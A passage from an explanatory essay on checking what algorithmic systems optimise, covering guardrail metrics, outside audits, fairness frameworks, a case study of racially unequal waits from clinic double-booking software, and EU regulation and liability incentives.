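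The team should decide in advance how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose 2% of users complain in a typical week, and the team will accept a rise of 0.1 percentage points. It tests a new version with about 67,000 users in each group and estimates a rise of 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.20. The rise isn't statistically significant, so a team that looks only for significant harm would launch. But the interval includes rises of up to twice the tolerance. If the rule is that the whole interval must stay within the tolerance, the version fails for lack of evidence. If the estimate stayed the same, the team would need about nine times as many users to bring the upper end down to 0.10.

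Small harms can also add up. If 40 releases in a year each raise complaints by 0.05 points, each stays within the tolerance, but the share of users who complain doubles from 2% to 4%. A holdout group that received none of the year's releases would reveal this. Adding more guardrails increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release sets off at least one alarm 64% of the time. A team that sees so many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

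A guardrail metric that can block a launch becomes another target for the team to optimise. If the metric is the number of complaints, the team can lower it by fixing the problem or by moving the complaint form to a page that few people find. A survey of randomly chosen users, run by people who aren't responsible for the launch, would be harder to manipulate this way.

Engagement can be a guardrail instead of the objective. According to Meta (2022), Instagram's engineers built a model to find the notifications that changed what people did, and substantially cut the number they sent with no decline in engagement. Facebook's year-long test shows the risk of relying on such a check too soon.

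### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside a company have found ways to do some of this without its help.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What volunteers see on a website, and how they respond if the order changes | What they see in a phone app, or how people who post would adapt |
| Donated data, such as a download of one's own history or a screenshot of screen time | Use over long periods, including on phones | Anything about people who won't share |
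| Legal access | Internal records that the law covers | Effects the company never recorded |
| The operator's own tests | Effects of changing the system for whole towns or for years | Most effects on people without accounts |

Researchers used browser extensions to audit X's feed and to run the experiments that moved hostile posts up or down. Other methods depend more on each platform's rules. Aral and colleagues asked participants to connect with research accounts, which let them check the participants' contact lists, and collected X users' histories through the company's data interface. Instagram's restrictions prevented them from collecting similar information there.

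Donated data can also show what happens when many users change their behaviour together. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks, and proved it with screenshots. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues report that for every 10 minutes the students cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. Earlier studies in which people left a platform individually found increases of between 0.9 and 4.1 minutes. The Chicago project had no randomised control group, so the difference may have other causes. Two of the researchers hold shares in NOMO, the company that supplied data for the study.

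The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. This could give them the results of past tests and holdouts, but it doesn't let them order new experiments. Only the operator can switch a whole city to a new version or withhold a change from a random group for a year.

But the operator may know less than the neighbours about people who never use its product. On the school street, the firm controls where the vans go, while the council can count near misses and measure noise. If the firm kept its vans off the street in randomly chosen weeks and gave the council the dates afterwards, the council could estimate the vans' effect without seeing the planner's code.

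## How an objective check is carried out and who requires it

A count of vans outside a school is useful only if someone has decided what the route planner is for, whose interests matter and what the firm will do if the count is too high. Three frameworks can help with these decisions. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) is a manual based on the team's work with dozens of health-care organisations. Two members of the team had also worked on the hospital-cost study. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses the social-science idea of *validity*, which means that a test or model measures what its designers intend. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) lists the choices about values that people make, often without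 noticing, when they turn a decision into an optimisation problem.

The following procedure draws on all three.

1. State the decision and the goal. Write down who decides, what the alternatives are and why software should help.
2. Name the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, and the actual target, which is what the model predicts. Do the same for any later step that turns predictions into actions.
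3. List everyone affected, including people who never use the system, and mark those whose interests the objective counts.
4. Compare outcomes across groups on the ideal target. If nobody has recorded it, use several stand-ins with different weaknesses.
5. Look for costs that the objective leaves out, or that it counts only in total.
6. Choose a repair, such as a new label, a different objective, a limit or another way of making the decision. If nothing works, withdraw the system.
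7. Set a date to check again, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new version.

The second step is harder than it looks. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a hospital team that calls its software a "risk engine". The team's leader, when asked which variable it predicts, says that it predicts risk. The software actually predicts next year's medical costs, but this appears only in the developer's promotional material. The Playbook therefore begins with an inventory of every score that informs a decision, and puts one senior person in charge of it.

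Technical training doesn't remove the difficulty. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, report a class exercise with 37 students who had all taken a machine-learning course. In the group that chose organ transplants, students disagreed about whether the model decided who *should* get an organ or predicted who *would*. Another group named the spread of fake news as a harm but didn't say who it hurt. The students had half an hour, so the exercise shows only that these questions are hard to answer quickly.

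Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. A child-welfare worker might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. Records of second calls to the hotline, for example, can include children who were not harmed and miss harm that nobody called about. People are also more likely to call about poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk.

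The Playbook illustrates the fourth step with an example of missing data. A health organisation wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on all patients would treat untested patients as healthy, so the organisation trained its model on tested patients and applied it to everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk.

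### Where the frameworks disagree

Under the Playbook, a team first tries a better label, then looks for better data or another source, and suspends the system only if these fail. Coston and colleagues object to checklists that ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, because such questions encourage people to "deploy by default". Coston and colleagues instead ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. The Playbook's order makes sense for a system already in use, since switching it off may also hurt people, but Coston and colleagues' approach seems better before anything has been built.

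They also differ on how much attention inputs need. In the Playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues advise teams to concentrate on the target, and say that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. Coston and colleagues want evidence that each input has a plausible connection to the outcome. The Playbook's advice goes too far, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues got better selections from the hospital data by removing inputs while keeping cost as the label.

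Coston and colleagues treat validity as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Laufer and colleagues focus more on what happens once the measurements are right. They point out that any decision can be made "optimal" by choosing a suitable objective and ruling out enough alternatives, so calling a decision optimal doesn't justify it.

They also explain why it matters whether a value enters the formula as a constraint or as part of the objective. If a property developer must include a minimum number of low-rent flats, the most profitable plan will probably include exactly that number, because the constraint gives the developer no reason to exceed it. Putting the value in the objective has its own problem, since a car company that maximised only safety would build cars that never moved.

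### Double-booked patients

Clinics often book two patients into one slot because some patients won't turn up. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this in two stages. A model predicts each patient's chance of attending. An optimiser then chooses the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

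Schedules that minimise cost put the patients most likely to be absent into double-booked slots, or just after them, so those who do come tend to wait longer. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were less likely to attend, and found that the standard scheduling method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's press report, *Study*.

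The decision here is who gets which slot, and the goal is to see patients promptly without wasting the doctor's time. A clinic filling slots needs to forecast every missed appointment, because the doctor is idle whatever the reason for the absence. The usual label covers all of these, including those where the patient had no transport, but the Playbook says that a no-show model should predict *voluntary* absences. Voluntary absences would be the right target for deciding whom to charge for a missed appointment, and involuntary absences for deciding whom to offer a lift.

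Past decisions may also affect the label. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggests that long waits may discourage patients and lead to more missed appointments. The software would then double-book the same patients again because of those absences.

The list of people affected includes patients, doctors and receptionists, as well as relatives and employers who lose time when a patient waits. Comparing accuracy across groups isn't enough, because a model could predict attendance equally well for Black and other patients and the optimiser would still give them different waits.

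The fifth step reveals the fault. The objective includes waiting time, but only as a total across all patients, regardless of who waits. Suppose 10 Black patients and 20 others attend a session, and the clinic can choose among three schedules that keep the doctor equally busy.

| Invented schedule | Average wait, Black patients | Average wait, other patients | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 660 minutes |
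| Lowest wait for whichever group waits longer | 22 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 670 minutes |
| Predictions ignored | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 750 minutes |

The first schedule scores best on the usual objective. The second adds only 10 minutes in total, or 20 seconds per patient, and nearly closes the gap. The third also closes the gap, but adds 90 minutes.

Samorani and colleagues propose a repair that works like the second row. It leaves the predictions unchanged and minimises the waiting time of the racial group that would otherwise wait longest. In their tests on simulated and real data, it eliminated the disparity at a "similar schedule cost". Another version of the abstract reports "no significant increase" in cost. The schedule cost may still rise, so a clinic should calculate the change using its own patients and its own weight on overtime.

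Methods that didn't use race failed to achieve both low cost and equal waits. According to Jercich, removing socioeconomic information from the data didn't close the gap either. Shanklin and colleagues also suggest a constraint, such as requiring that Black patients get at least 20% of the desirable slots if they make up 30% of patients. The argument about low-rent flats suggests that the optimiser would often give them exactly 20%.

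Some people will think the repair unfair because, in the invented example, it makes the other patients wait 2.5 minutes longer. Samorani and colleagues assume that it is wrong to penalise Black patients for a lower predicted attendance rate, which they link to socioeconomic obstacles rooted in past discrimination. But an objective based on race doesn't directly help a White patient who depends on the same unreliable bus. A clinic could instead help patients with transport or stop double-booking, and it is more likely to consider these options if it asks whether it needs the algorithm at all.

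The law may also limit the choice. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the United States regulated the explicit use of race in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care. A clinic would need to check whether this is still true. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, warns in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked* that some patients may question the need for a change and others may take offence that the bias occurred.

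The clinic should check again after any new version of the predictor, and perhaps six months after changing the objective. If shorter waits bring more patients back, the old predictions will underestimate attendance, and both patients will turn up for double-booked slots more often.

### Three ways to record the result

Laufer and colleagues recommend documenting what a system optimises. One format is the *reward report*, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reinforcement learning systems. It states what the designers want to optimise, what they left out and who can change it, and the team adds an entry with each revision.

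*Hazard analysis* comes from safety engineering. In STPA, a common method, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask what could go wrong if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time or stopped too soon. This method suits the search for faulty objectives because it can find hazards that arise even when every component works as designed.

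ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and benefits as well as harms.

| Record | Where it starts | A possible entry for the clinic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward report | The objective and its history | "Replaced total waiting with the longer group average; total waiting rose 1.5%" | The team that chose the objective usually writes it |
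| Hazard analysis | Losses and the actions that could cause them | "Both patients in a double-booked slot arrive, and one leaves without seeing the doctor" | Analysts may overlook small losses spread over many people |
| Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 | The people affected | "Waits by race, income and distance from the clinic" | The standard doesn't say how much harm is acceptable |

A clinic that often adjusts its objective would probably benefit most from the reward report. Hazard analysis is more useful before launch, when the design is still easy to change.

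There is little direct evidence that any of these records changes decisions. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that ethics guidelines have little influence on what developers do, partly because the guidelines are too abstract. A record of specific choices may have more influence, but that is a guess.

Even a much more thorough check can be out of date by the time it produces results, as happened with the American lender Upstart. In 2020, Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let a law firm examine its lending model. Black and colleagues recount that the reviewers found a legally relevant difference between the model's selection rates for Black and White applicants. The reviewers tried many combinations of inputs and found a less discriminatory model, though it performed somewhat worse. By then, Upstart had updated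 the model under review. Automatic comparisons for each new version would reduce this problem, so there is good reason to tie the seventh step to versions as well as dates.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes part of this procedure compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks.

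Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the recommender system. Article 37 also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

These duties cover effects on people who don't use the platform, which most product tests miss. But the company does the first assessment itself, and the articles don't require it to publish its ranking weights or test a different objective.

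In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, though the company could contest the finding. The case matters because the Commission was challenging TikTok's design and risk assessment rather than the removal of particular posts.

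The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Public bodies and some other users of these systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

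The list includes emergency triage but doesn't clearly include routine appointments. These provisions may therefore not require a European clinic that runs the same double-booking software to check the software's objective. Coston and colleagues note that Canada made impact assessments compulsory in 2019 for government agencies that use algorithms.

### If the operator profits from the harm

Checking the objective may seem naive if the operator already knows that it is harmful and makes money from it. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. For example, a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company's objective is the same whether or not it knew about the conditions, so an inspector needs other evidence to tell whether the omission was deliberate.

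A dated report of a check can provide that evidence, because its readers can no longer claim ignorance. An operator that suspects bad news may therefore prefer not to check, so voluntary checks will mostly correct careless omissions.

Suppose a platform makes £10 million a year more from a harmful objective than from a repaired one, and the harm to other people amounts to £30 million.

An internal audit doesn't change this calculation, because the auditors report to people who would have to give up £10 million. They do know the system and can test it before launch, and Benbouzid and colleagues credit internal audits with encouraging good documentation.

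An outside audit adds the risk of a penalty. If the audit has a 5% chance each year of leading to a £100 million fine, the expected cost is £5 million a year, which is too little to change a purely profit-seeking operator's decision. Auditors will find more if they can run their own experiments, since a dishonest company can choose which documents to show them. Benbouzid and colleagues also warn that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality can't reveal blind spots. They recommend asking developers to argue in writing that the system is good enough, then testing the argument. Even so, an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient.

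Liability makes the operator pay the people it harms. If victims can prove and recover a fifth of the losses, the platform pays £6 million, which is still less than it gains. Lawsuits work better for a refused loan than for six extra minutes in a waiting room, because few patients would sue over the wait. Lawsuits don't always require proof of intent. In the 1977 case *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, which the Playbook cites, the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used height and weight requirements as proxies for the strength its jobs required. The requirements excluded many women, and the prison system hadn't tested strength directly.

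A tax equal to the full £30 million would make the repair worthwhile, whatever the operator knew or intended. But the government has to measure the harm first, and putting a price on hostility between political parties is much harder than counting vans on a street. If the government measures only a quarter of the harm, the tax is £7.5 million, and the platform pays it instead of making the repair. The platform may also shift the harm to something the tax doesn't cover.

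In this example, the audit and liability together cost the platform £11 million, just enough to make the repair worthwhile. An audit may also produce the evidence that victims need in court. A regulator facing a deliberate and profitable harm should therefore probably use both audits and liability, and add a tax where the harm is easy to measure. The clinic may not need any of these measures. If equal waits cost it as little as the tests suggest, an internal check could be enough to persuade its managers to change the objective.
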